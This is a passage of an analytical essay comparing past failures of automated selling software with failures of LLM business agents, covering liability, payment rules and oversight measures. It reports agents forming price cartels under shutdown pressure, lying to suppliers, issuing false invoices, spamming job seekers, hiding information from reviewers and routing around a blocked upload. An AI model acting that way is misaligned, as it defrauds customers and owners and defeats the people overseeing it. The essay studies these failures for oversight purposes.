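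Petersson answers that the test gives the agent an incentive to misbehave but doesn't tell it to, much as the tax system rewards anyone who gets away with fraud. The differences between models support him. GPT-5.5 rejected every cartel in games where Fable 5 kept proposing them, and Opus 5.5 refused to do what Opus 5 had done in every game. The instructions may well bring out bad conduct, but they don't make it inevitable. Real owners also tell their agents to make a profit, although few threaten to switch the agent off.

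A third objection comes from Anthropic's own tests. In July, the company said that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour of its recent models, as TechFeed reports. Five days later, the same model was in the news for cartels. Both findings could be right, because an audit that averages over many kinds of situation can give a low rate for a model that deceives people mainly when it is bargaining for money. Anthropic's audits also have a version of the simulation problem. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic found signs in 32% of the audit transcripts for Opus 5 that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure for the later Claude Mythos 5.2 was 43%. Anthropic has said little about whether this made those choices better or worse.

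Andon Labs has responded to the doubts about simulation by making its tests more realistic. One method is to recreate a situation from a real business. After a Gemini model running one of its radio stations played a Nazi marching song at a listener's request, the company put the same request to four models 25 times each. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. The same method could test how models respond to a rival's offer to fix prices, once a real agent has received one.

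Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment outside simulation, in which seven agents each got $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. Over 72 hours, one running on Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, though Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Another, running on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. None of the seven earned anything. The experiment did not test price competition, but it suggests that agents' misbehavior is not limited to simulations with imaginary victims.

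Andon Labs now also has a real-world contest, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents think up their own businesses and compete to make the largest profit. One of them, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177. Agents with so few customers have little to gain from fixing prices.

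## Who was expected to check, and who paid

When an Andon Labs agent made a bad deal, the company that had set up the agent usually also owned the business and paid for the mistake. In ordinary online selling, these roles are often divided among a seller, a firm whose software sets the price or writes the ad, and a platform such as Amazon or Google that shows the result to the public. Each can assume that one of the others is checking.

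Sometimes one company does two of the jobs. Solid Gold Bomb wrote its own T-shirt script, and Google both made the keyword insertion feature and ran the ads.

| Case | Who could have checked beforehand | Who noticed | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Low Priced Women" ad | The advertiser and Google | Someone using Google | Mainly the people it insulted |
| "Keep Calm" shirts | Solid Gold Bomb and Amazon | Amazon shoppers | The people they insulted, Solid Gold Bomb and its workers |
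| *The Making of a Fly* | Both sellers, the makers of their repricers and Amazon | A biology laboratory | Probably nobody, apart from some lost sales |
| Penny sales of 2014 | The sellers, RepricerExpress and Amazon | A competitor, bargain hunters and a few sellers | Mainly the sellers |
| Auschwitz ornaments | The seller and Amazon | The Auschwitz museum | Mainly the people they distressed |

Outsiders noticed most of the failures but could not correct them. The penny sales led to the longest dispute over money, because the losses were large and the seller, the software maker and the platform were separate companies.

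### After the penny sales

RepricerExpress had advertised its tool as "risk free", so sellers had little reason to watch it on a Friday night. The staff of Go2Games, a video games retailer, were at their Christmas party when its prices fell, according to Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company*. KitGuru reported that some sellers who noticed couldn't reach Amazon because its telephone support team had gone home.

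Go2Games managed to stop orders from its own warehouse but not from Amazon's. Its director, Craig Constantinides, estimated in City A.M.'s *Small businesses make plea to Amazon customers over 1p glitch* that the error had affected £358,000 of stock. Customers would have paid £262 for all of it. Over the weekend, Amazon automatically shipped 220 of the orders. Channel 4 News put the value of the shipped goods at £10,990.78, for which Go2Games received £146.59, an average of about 67p per order for games worth about £50.

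Every check before the sale had failed, but stopping orders afterward prevented nearly all of the possible loss. Only about 3% of the affected stock, by value, had left the warehouses.

Other sellers gave these figures:

- Kiddymania, a fancy dress company, said it had lost £20,000 overnight.
- Pens and Leather, an American seller, had potentially lost about $80,000 of stock.
- Martin Le Corre's toy and housewares business expected a cost of over £100,000.
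- Cloudseller, which sold furniture and electrical goods, said Amazon had charged it about £4,800 in fees after customers bought 12,000 products.

The Kiddymania and Cloudseller figures come from City A.M.'s *Amazon glitch sparks outrage as thousands of products sold for 1p*, and Le Corre's from KABC's *Amazon glitch let shoppers buy anything for a penny* (2014). The sellers gave these figures within days of the glitch, when some did not yet know how many orders Amazon would cancel. Go2Games' confirmed loss was a small fraction of what it could have lost, so some of the other sellers' losses may also have turned out lower than reported.

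Disappointed customers left bad reviews for sellers who cancelled orders, although Amazon promised not to penalise sellers for the error. One customer complained that a shop would normally have honoured the price "out of courtesy". EcommerceBytes quoted a seller who said that some businesses had already lost the Buy Box because of the feedback. Stuart Cameron, who sold cosmetics, said his account's health rating had gone from excellent to poor within hours. He expected to lose orders for months.

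Derry Daily reported that RepricerExpress at first said Amazon would compensate the sellers. Amazon then refused and told them to contact the software company. According to sellers cited in SCMP's *Amazon refuses to compensate retailers over 1p price glitch*, RepricerExpress had not offered compensation either. On 17 December, Go2Games still had no firm answer from either company. It is unclear whether any seller recovered money later.

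After Go2Games published an appeal, a few customers returned their purchases, and some told the company they had felt "a bit like vultures". Others demanded delivery. Jess Wright of Go2Games thought most of them believed they were buying from Amazon itself, so nobody would get hurt.

Edwin Coe's *Amazon sellers seek recovery of financial losses after glitch* suggested three ways for sellers to recoup their losses. The first was to recover the goods from the buyers. In English law, a contract is void if one side makes a mistake about a term and the other knows it, or must have known. That seems a strong argument against the customer who ordered 59 mobile phones at a penny each. But Go2Games would have had to pursue buyers over orders worth about £50 on average, which would rarely justify a lawyer's fee.

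The second was a claim against Lucid Interactive, which supplied RepricerExpress. Its licence warned that the software might contain errors and excluded liability for lost business profits. Edwin Coe doubted that a court would enforce such terms after a failure this basic, and thought sellers might also show that the company had not used reasonable skill and care. The third was a claim against Amazon, which still seemed to be dispatching penny orders on Monday afternoon, almost three days after the error, and by then could no longer say that it hadn't known about it.

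### Approval before publication and removal after complaints

The law mostly let platforms wait for complaints instead of checking items before the public saw them. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) generally stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of material that someone else supplied, with exceptions that include federal crimes and intellectual property. The European Union's E-Commerce Directive (2000) protected a company that unknowingly stored illegal material, if it acted quickly once it knew. The directive also barred governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users posted.

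The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) keeps that protection and the ban on general monitoring but adds duties. Platforms must give people a way to report illegal content. All but small marketplaces must collect traders' identity details before letting them sell, and make reasonable efforts to check at random whether official databases list the traders' products as illegal.

These laws would have made little difference to most of the early failures, because an offensive shirt or a $23.7 million textbook is not necessarily illegal.

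Waiting for complaints saves a platform money because the public does the checking. But offensive products stay up until someone objects, which took about a year for the "Keep Calm" shirts, and complaints are nearly useless against an error that does its damage within an hour. Checking in advance can fail too, as it did when Facebook approved ProPublica's test ads.

Section 230 may give less protection when the platform's own software creates the material. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a US appeals court held that Section 230 did not cover questions that a flat-sharing site had written and required its users to answer. A platform that uses an LLM to write a seller's ad seems closer to that site than to one that only displays what its users write, though courts could still distinguish it from Roommates.com.

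### The airline and its chatbot

A company that puts a chatbot on its own website can't easily argue that someone else is responsible for what it says. Air Canada tried this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small case in British Columbia, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled in the customer's favour.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for a partial refund, which Air Canada refused. One of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

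Moffatt had to establish five things to show negligent misrepresentation:

1. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue or misleading.
3. It had been negligent in making the statement.
4. The customer had reasonably relied on it.
5. The customer had lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

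Many articles about AI cite the decision, but it carries limited legal weight because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind the courts. In a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem superficially. Air Canada also failed to produce the contract terms it relied on, so a company that produced its terms might do better. Rivers also did not explain how much testing would have counted as reasonable care, which is what a company with a chatbot most needs to know.

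Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the case may not have involved an LLM. The tribunal's reasoning applies either way, because it covers any statement on a company's website, however the company produced it. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools.

A California law has since barred arguments like Air Canada's. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault.

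Moffatt concerned a false statement. A bad bargain, such as an agent's promise to sell a Cybertruck for a dollar, raises the legal question of mistake instead. The agent's owner could argue that no customer can have thought the price was genuine. That argument would not help with a tungsten cube sold slightly below cost, because the customer had no reason to suspect an error.

Deciding what the other side knew is harder when that side is also software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at an exchange. Singapore's Court of Appeal let the sales stand. The program could only follow its instructions, so the majority asked what its programmer had known. An LLM agent might write in its reasoning that a price is obviously wrong and then accept it. Courts would then have to decide whether its owner also counts as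 having known.

### Mistakes by shopping agents

Payment companies have responded faster than courts to agents that buy things. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* explains that a bank will treat an agent much like a friend who has borrowed a customer's card. If the friend buys the wrong thing, the bank still regards the payment as authorised. US federal rules let people dispute unauthorised charges and certain billing errors, but KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that banks say the customer may be responsible for an authorised agent's misunderstanding.

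Visa published a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Its rules make the cardholder responsible "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction" (quoted in TinyFish's company newsletter, *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*). They also require defined payment instructions. But TinyFish found no category in Visa's or Mastercard's public dispute guides for a purchase in which an agent misread its instructions.

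American Express has promised more. Four days before Visa's framework, it announced protection against mistakes by AI agents (Fortune, 2026). The terms in its *The next generation of commerce* cover US credit cards and only agents registered with the company. The agent must send American Express a record of what the customer approved, and the customer must first try to return the item where possible.

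If a customer approves a blue raincoat in medium for under $80 and the agent buys a large one, the record shows the error and the customer could claim. If the customer had asked for the "best" raincoat, American Express might refuse, because it says claims may not be available for subjective requests. That is understandable, but vague requests leave an agent the most room to go wrong. American Express's page also describes the protection as something for the future, although Kiplinger wrote in November 2026 that American Express was the only card provider offering it.

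JPMorgan Chase blocks AI agents that shop with a card number a customer has given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). The payment company Stripe uses one-time virtual cards to get agents' purchases through. Merchants say these count as commercial cards and cost more to accept, so shops pay more whether or not an agent makes a mistake.

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Banks therefore have a practical reason for caution, because they can't tell whether the agent was faulty or the customer has changed their mind.

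### Who should bear the loss

The **deployer** is the business or person who puts the agent to work. The case for making the deployer pay is that it chose to use the agent and profits from it. A toy seller knows roughly what a toy should cost and can set a minimum price. The deployer is also the easiest party for an injured customer to find. Moffatt could name the airline but would have had trouble finding out who had built its chatbot. But a deployer can't inspect or repair the software. A seller who had entered sensible minimum prices in RepricerExpress could still lose thousands of pounds.

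A **developer** can protect all its customers with one repair, but it has less reason to pay for testing if its licence leaves every loss with them. At a panel covered by PYMNTS, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That rule works well for the raincoat, but it is less clear for a shop agent told only to make a profit, because a foolish discount does not clearly exceed that instruction.

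Liability could also ruin a small developer. If 2,000 sellers, the number Feedvisor gave, had each lost as much as Go2Games, RepricerExpress would have owed almost £22 million. Charlotte Bowyer of the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed new protection for sellers in her debate with Palmer, *As vendors count the cost of the Amazon 1p glitch*. She argued that sellers had accepted the licence voluntarily, that more protection would make the tools more expensive, and that reputation was the best regulator. But reputation is a weak safeguard against a rare failure, because customers may see no warning until it happens.

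The platform sees prices from many sellers and can stop a sale after everyone else has missed the error. Stephen Palmer of TV Village, the seller whose customer ordered the 59 phones, blamed RepricerExpress but still wanted Amazon to do more to stop orders at incorrect prices from shipping. But a platform can't always tell a mistake from a clearance sale, and if it paid for every pricing error, sellers would have less reason to set price limits.

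It seems best to let an injured outsider claim from the deployer first, and let the deployer recover its loss from the developer or platform if either was at fault. The outsider then doesn't have to work out which company's software failed. A large company can negotiate contracts that make this recovery possible, but it may still face two disputes at once. *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm whose purchasing agent agrees with other buyers' agents to hold down suppliers' prices. The firm could face antitrust scrutiny while also fighting its AI supplier over who should have prevented the agreement. A small seller normally has to accept the supplier's standard terms, and may be unable to recover its loss unless a court sets those terms aside.

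## Which failure patterns carry over to language-model agents

A small seller who can't recover a loss from its software supplier is better off foreseeing it. Past failures can help predict such losses only if LLM agents fail for the same reasons. An agent that sells a MacBook for $5 looks a lot like a repricer that sells a toy for a penny, but only the agent had a way to detect that its price was absurd.

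The table compares five failure patterns. The last column separates comparisons that someone has published from those inferred from how the two systems worked.

| Failure pattern | Early case | Agent case | Same cause? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations nobody examined | "Low priced women" | A $1 sale that included special orders | Largely | Inference |
| No limit on implausible values | The $23.7 million fly book | MacBooks for $5, and purchases of a fake deal | Partly | Inference |
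| Automated parties reacting to each other | The fly book | Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena | Mostly only the look | Published |
| A proxy measure pursued | eBay's credited sales | The bank balance in Vending-Bench | Yes | Inference |
| Action faster than notice | The penny sales | $12,000 of false invoices in 72 hours | Yes | Published for automation in general, inference for these cases |

### Parts that nobody tried together

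eBay's ad joined an ordinary template to an ordinary keyword, and the Cybertruck for a dollar came about in a similar way. A one-dollar sale can be a sensible promotion for snacks, and taking special orders is a useful service. Together they let a customer name any product in the world and buy it for a dollar.

In both cases, nobody had examined the combination before the public could use it. Solid Gold Bomb had a finite list of slogans, which someone could have read in two days. But an agent makes up its offers during conversations, so its owner has no list to read beforehand.

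The agent's one advantage is that it can examine the combination itself. The agent behind the Cybertruck offer estimated the cost of its sale as soon as someone asked whether it was viable.

### Deals too good to be true

A test of agents as buyers suggests that many LLMs don't reliably use what they know about prices. An LLM has a rough idea of what a book or a laptop costs even if nobody sets a limit, so it should be harder to fool than the fly book's sellers, who apparently had no maximum price.

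In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) reported in November that nine models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. Only Claude Opus never bought it. If each model had an equal share of the runs, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average.

Claude Opus's record suggests that a model could detect the fake, so a lack of information probably doesn't explain the other models' purchases. However, a model that refused to buy anything would also have a perfect score, so avoiding the fake is impressive only if the model still buys genuine bargains.

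An agent may also fail to look for the information that shows a deal is bad. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*, describes an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University in which eight models chose between packets of coffee. The models had to request each piece of information separately, and in some sessions each request had a simulated cost of $10. The table shows how often the models chose the packet with the lowest price per unit of weight.

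| Instruction | Free requests | $10 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Vague goal | 89% | 29% |
| Find the lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and the charge applied, the models often did not ask how much the packets weighed. Claudius had similarly quoted prices for tungsten cubes without looking up what they cost.

Skipping the check can be reasonable, because it makes no sense to pay $10 to save a few cents on coffee. The models may have made the same calculation as a seller who doesn't read the T-shirts they sell. A clear instruction made the models check far more often, even when checking was expensive.

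Other tests also found frequent errors. Shopping agents tested by Visa failed nearly half the time on tasks such as buying a television, according to *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026). *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a study in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned the shopper away.

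Unlike the fly book's price, these failures stem partly from a scammer's efforts to make the offer look plausible. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reports that scammers now use AI to produce convincing copies of real shops. A maximum price would have limited the book's price, but a scammer can choose a price that passes any such check.

Researchers disagree about how easily sales tactics sway agents. MIT Media Lab researchers found agents far more susceptible than people to nudges, small changes in how a shop presents its products. Sabbah and Acar (*Research*, *Harvard Business Review*, 2026) tested eight common promotional tactics on four models. Only product ratings consistently influenced the models as they do human buyers, while crossed-out prices and claims of scarcity had inconsistent or even negative effects. Both findings could be right if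 agents are easily influenced, but not always in the direction the seller wants.

### Software reacting to software

*Can algos collude?*, an article on the financial news site Risk.net, uses the fly book to introduce the question of whether pricing algorithms could collude against customers. The book resembles the vending-machine cartels in that automated sellers raised prices in response to each other. But the vending agents raised prices because they expected to earn more, while the booksellers' software would have kept multiplying prices whether or not anyone was buying.

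The book's price rose because the product of the two sellers' multipliers was greater than 1. In the market experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues, LLMs that reason before answering often chose tit-for-tat rules, which copy the rival's price. When both sellers copy, both multipliers are 1, so the price stays where it started, even if it started high.

These reasoning models reached substantially higher prices than people did in the same market. Models without reasoning undercut their rivals more often, and their prices stayed low. The more capable models were therefore worse for customers. A high price cap would not have helped customers either, because $3 is an ordinary price for water.

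The onion contract is a closer match for the book-pricing failure, because neither Claudius nor its supervising agent questioned the plan, just as each bookseller's software accepted a price that the other's had produced. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that bad patterns can spread faster among agents that are too closely connected and too similar. The onion contract may be an example of this, but that is an inference, and one incident is weak evidence for it.

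### Measures that hide the problem

eBay's credited sales and the bank balance in Vending-Bench are both easy to count and leave out something important. The credited sales left out whether the ads had caused them, and the balance leaves out whether the agent earned its money honestly. In both cases people chose the number and the software increased it.

A language-model agent can fail in more ways than older bidding software. eBay's software could waste money by overpaying for clicks, but it couldn't write to a supplier and lie about what a competitor charged.

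A measure can also hide a problem when no agent is optimizing for that measure. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, LLM agents traded goods for people, who did not approve the deals or advise the agents once trading began. Anthropic ran the market four times. In the run that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and 69 agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. In two of the other runs, each participant had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

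People with Opus agents closed about two more deals on average than people with agents running a weaker model, and got better prices. Yet the two groups rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 and 4.05 out of 7, according to figures Parekh quotes in *AI*. Of 28 people who had both models in different runs, 11 preferred the run with the weaker one.

A company that judged these agents by customer satisfaction would have concluded they were equally good. Anthropic found the gap only by comparing the two models in the same market, much as eBay needed an experiment to learn what its ads were worth.

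### Damage before anyone looks

The penny sales lasted about an hour on a Friday evening, when few sellers were watching. The agent that billed strangers for work it hadn't done was able to continue for three days. Both failures happened because the software could act many times before its owner reacted. The outcomes differed partly because Amazon's warehouses shipped many of the penny orders, while Bottleneck Labs could still cancel the invoices.

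Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply older research on automation to this problem. They argue that agents produce plans, actions and text faster than users can meaningfully review them, and that users who have to approve one step after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. This is a position paper, and several of its examples come from programmers supervising coding agents, so its argument may not apply to a shopkeeper who approves a few orders a day.

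Even slow failures can go unnoticed. Luna overlooked its own attendance policy for months, though events moved slowly enough for any manager to follow.

### What the old programs could not do

An LLM can judge a whole slogan, so it can detect what is wrong with "Keep Calm and Hit Her" without a list of every bad pair of words. This removes the main cause of the T-shirt scandal if someone asks the model and acts on the answer. The sellers who published ChatGPT's refusals as product names did not act on them. Models also differ in what they will do, as Andon Labs found with the Nazi marching song.

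Agents also fail in ways that a script could not. Reporters talked Claudius into giving away its stock, as PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) also reports, but a repricer does not respond to arguments. A repricer also could not invent a payment account, as Claudius did.

Planning makes a bigger difference. A review of each shipment might miss Grok 4.7's policy of hiding duplicates, because the agent hides them by leaving them out of its messages. Agents outside commerce also exceeded their instructions in 2026. Mitchell and colleagues list silently deleted files and unauthorised financial transactions among the risks.

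### The failures and successes nobody counted

The babies, the shirts and the fly book are famous because they are funny or shocking, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often automated selling goes wrong. A 2017 European Commission report, cited by Hillenbrand and colleagues, found that most online firms tracked competitors' prices and that two-thirds of those used pricing software. At least a third of online firms were therefore using it, and very few of them ever made the news.

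Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, took a more representative approach by following the sellers of 1,641 best-selling products for four months. They identified more than 500 sellers who seemed to set prices with algorithms. This count helps show how common pricing software was, but not what share of its prices were mistakes.

Selection can also hide failures. eBay wasted a lot of money on advertising for years, but shoppers couldn't see the waste. The famous cases may therefore make absurd output from software seem more common than it is, and unnoticed errors seem rarer.

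In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow describes a related problem in accident investigations. Investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame them both, without looking at the plants that had both conditions and no accident. They may therefore miss a third condition, C, that also had to be present.

The fly book's price may have passed a million dollars partly because one seller's pricing rule had no maximum and a rival's rule responded to it. Many sellers probably used similar pairs of rules without their prices ever rising that high. The difference may have been that this book was out of print, with only two new copies for sale. A third seller offering a new copy at a fixed $100 might have given profnath's software a sensible price to undercut.

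This objection rules out estimating failure rates from anecdotes, so an agent's owner can't use them to judge how much to worry. The anecdotes are still useful because one price spiral is enough to show that two reasonable pricing rules can together produce an absurd price.

Evidence about agents is better in this respect, because Manic's test and the coffee experiment counted successes as well as failures. The failure rates they measured still apply only to the situations the researchers chose. An agent that accepts an obviously fake deal 37% of the time in a test won't waste 37% of its owner's money, since most real offers aren't fake.

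The AI Incident Database includes the fly book, even though each seller's software apparently did little more than multiply the other's price. Its entry on products named after ChatGPT refusals, *Incident 625*, lists the 2017 phone cases as similar. This match between an older failure and a language-model one is a good one, because in both cases sellers published generated listings without reading them.

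But the database finds similar incidents by comparing their wording. The same list includes "Amazon Censors Gay Books" and unsuitable replies suggested by Gmail, which seem to have little in common with listings that nobody read. The database also has a stricter category, "variant", for incidents with the same causes, harms and AI system. An incident involving a T-shirt script could never be a variant of one involving an LLM agent, however similar their causes.

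The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that applies a different test. It classified Luna's false statements and attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan as an AI incident (*AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions*, 2026). When Microsoft's agents showed weaknesses in a simulated marketplace, the monitor filed the report as background information because nobody had come to harm (*Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities*, 2025). A count of incidents therefore leaves out warnings from experiments as well as ordinary successes. It can show that a kind of failure has recurred, but not how often it happens per sale.

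### Whether goals make the comparison useless

A critic could accept all this and still object that the old programs had no goals. They multiplied prices or joined words, whereas an agent pursues profit and can change its methods. On this view, we can learn very little about LLM agents from the fly book.

Research on accidents partly answers this, because it traces many of them to how people and machines work together rather than to the machine's task. In *Ironies of Automation*, which covers industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) observed that companies install an automatic system because it does the job better than an operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" if the computer decides faster than a person and considers more factors, because no one can then verify its decisions as it makes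 them.

Attention also limits how well people can monitor automated systems. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late, and argued that automatic systems should "fail obviously". An LLM's well-written account of a pricing team that doesn't exist is not an obvious failure in the way that a toy priced at 1p is.

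Bainbridge's argument that a person's attention wanders after about half an hour of monitoring explains why asking someone to watch an agent all day would achieve little, whatever the agent's goals. The argument fits most of the early cases less well. Fowler, for example, had never read the list carefully, so wandering attention wasn't his problem.

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where four failures, each easy to handle separately, interacted in a way that nobody foresaw. Perrow argued that such accidents are rare but inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that small failures can interact unexpectedly, and tightly coupled, so that one failure quickly leads to the next with no slack in between.

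By this standard, few of the early selling failures were normal accidents. Perrow excluded even Chernobyl and *Challenger* because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. The T-shirts were an avoidable mistake too. The penny sales resemble his example of a dam, which is simple but tightly coupled, so when one part fails, everything downstream fails too. The fly book is the closest to a normal accident, since two working rules interacted in a way neither seller expected, though a maximum price would have contained the problem.

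Several writers have applied Perrow's theory to AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites Maas's argument that AI systems are prone to normal accidents because they are opaque, interact quickly and serve competing objectives. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) adds that giving AI a broader role makes a system harder for its operators to understand. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that applying the theory to a particular deployment requires an account of the interactions involved.

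Perrow's theory can be applied to the shop agents. Their work is complex, because any customer's message can interact with any earlier promise, discount or note. It has mostly been loosely coupled, because people could cancel the Cybertruck and refuse to approve the MacBooks. If owners remove those chances to intervene to save time, the work will become more tightly coupled, and Perrow considered systems that are both complex and tightly coupled the most dangerous. This is an inference from his theory, and no shop has tested it.

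*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) describes how Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others, partly in reaction to Perrow, studied organisations that run dangerous technology and avoid accidents. Their work suggests that training and a commitment to safety can help prevent accidents. Perrow replies that the more optimistic theory did worse when Scott Sagan tested both against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system. Neither side's evidence comes from shops, where an owner can tolerate more mistakes and has less reason to spend money preventing them.

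The critic is still right about deception. Bainbridge and Perrow wrote about machines that might mislead an operator by accident, through a faulty signal or a confusing display. But Opus 5.5 lied to its suppliers to get a lower price, and the lie did not result from a faulty signal or an unexpected interaction between parts.

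## Which oversight measures carry over

Most measures that would have helped the early sellers still work against the same failures in agents. A price limit could have stopped one agent from selling a Cybertruck for a dollar, though it would not have stopped another, Opus 5.5, from lying to its suppliers. An agent also has more ways to lose money than a repricer does, and if a measure blocks one of them, the agent may find another.

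### Blocklists and approved lists

A blocklist catches only what somebody has thought to put on it. eBay banned more far-right merchandise after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, but Digiday's *Holes in eBay’s keyword blocklist are leading to ads for far-right merchandise* reports that plenty was still on sale. eBay's search box still suggested "boogaloo", a word associated with an extremist movement, and eBay was promoting a pistol part branded for the Oath Keepers, a militia. eBay said promoted listings went through the same filters as all other listings, so anything the filters missed could also become an ad.

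The computer scientist Megan Squire told Digiday that platforms struggle to keep up with such groups' names, symbols and phrases. Image filters have a similar weakness. Paul Bloore, a co-founder of the image search company TinEye, said that software trained to recognise swastikas might miss mirrored ones if its training pictures didn't include them.

In 2017 Facebook began allowing only ad-targeting terms it had approved, because removing the antisemitic categories that ProPublica had found did not fix the problem, according to Fox Business. At ten seconds a term, one person would need about four working years to check the 3 million terms Facebook withdrew, and 14 hours to check the 5,000 it restored. An approved list suits a shop with a fixed range of goods. It would have prevented the one-dollar Cybertruck, but it would also have blocked every legitimate special order.

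Applying a blocklist to an agent's actions is harder than applying one to words, because a tool's name may not reveal what it does. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared ways of sorting 120 tools by consequences such as spending money or deleting something. Keyword matching gave exactly the same labels as human annotators for 43% of the tools, and an LLM did so for 73%. When Yan simulated rules that forbade one kind of action, the LLM still let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped.

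Solid Gold Bomb's script would have skipped a banned verb, but an agent often looks for another way to do its task when something blocks it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work with software agents, notes that agents do this by design. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead.

### Price limits

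A maximum price would have limited the fly book's price spiral, and a working minimum outside the repricer would have stopped the penny sales. But a minimum that is too low gives little protection. In *Amazon pricing glitch has caused a £50,000+ loss*, a post on Amazon's seller forum, a seller describes raising a product's price from £179.99 to £199.99 and finding it on sale for £19.99 five minutes later. Customers bought all 330 units within minutes, and the seller put the loss at £59,400. A minimum of £170 would have blocked that price, but a minimum of £15 would have let it through.

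A limit on sudden large price changes would also have caught the error, even without a sensible minimum price, because the wrong price was 89% below the old one. Customers placed only about 40 orders, but some were for as many as 30 units. With a limit of one unit per order, the same orders would have cost the seller about £7,200.

Amazon does not disclose its default limits, except to say that they depend on a product's sales history. RepricerExpress therefore advised its customers to set their own.

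An agent's owner should put the limit in the software that takes the order, where the agent can't argue with it or forget it. The limit also has to cover more than the price. The agent that sold Ben $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 had not changed the price of anything in the shop. A better rule would compare the cash coming in with the cost of everything going out, including credit and refunds. (Emergency fare caps have the further difficulty that someone must first recognise the emergency.)

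### Reading everything, or a sample

If someone had spent ten seconds on each of Solid Gold Bomb's 529,493 listings, the job would have taken

529,493 × 10 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 1,471 hours

or about 37 working weeks. At an invented wage of $15 an hour, that is about $22,000, which is less than the $125,000 that Fowler expected to owe when his company closed, though he could not have known that in advance.

Checking a random sample is cheaper, but it is a poor way to find rare problems. Suppose 100 of the designs were offensive. The chance that one randomly chosen design is harmless is then 1 − 100/529,493, or 99.98%. The chance that 1,000 of them are all harmless is approximately that number multiplied by itself 1,000 times, so the chance of finding at least one offensive design is

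1 − (1 − 100/529,493)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 17%

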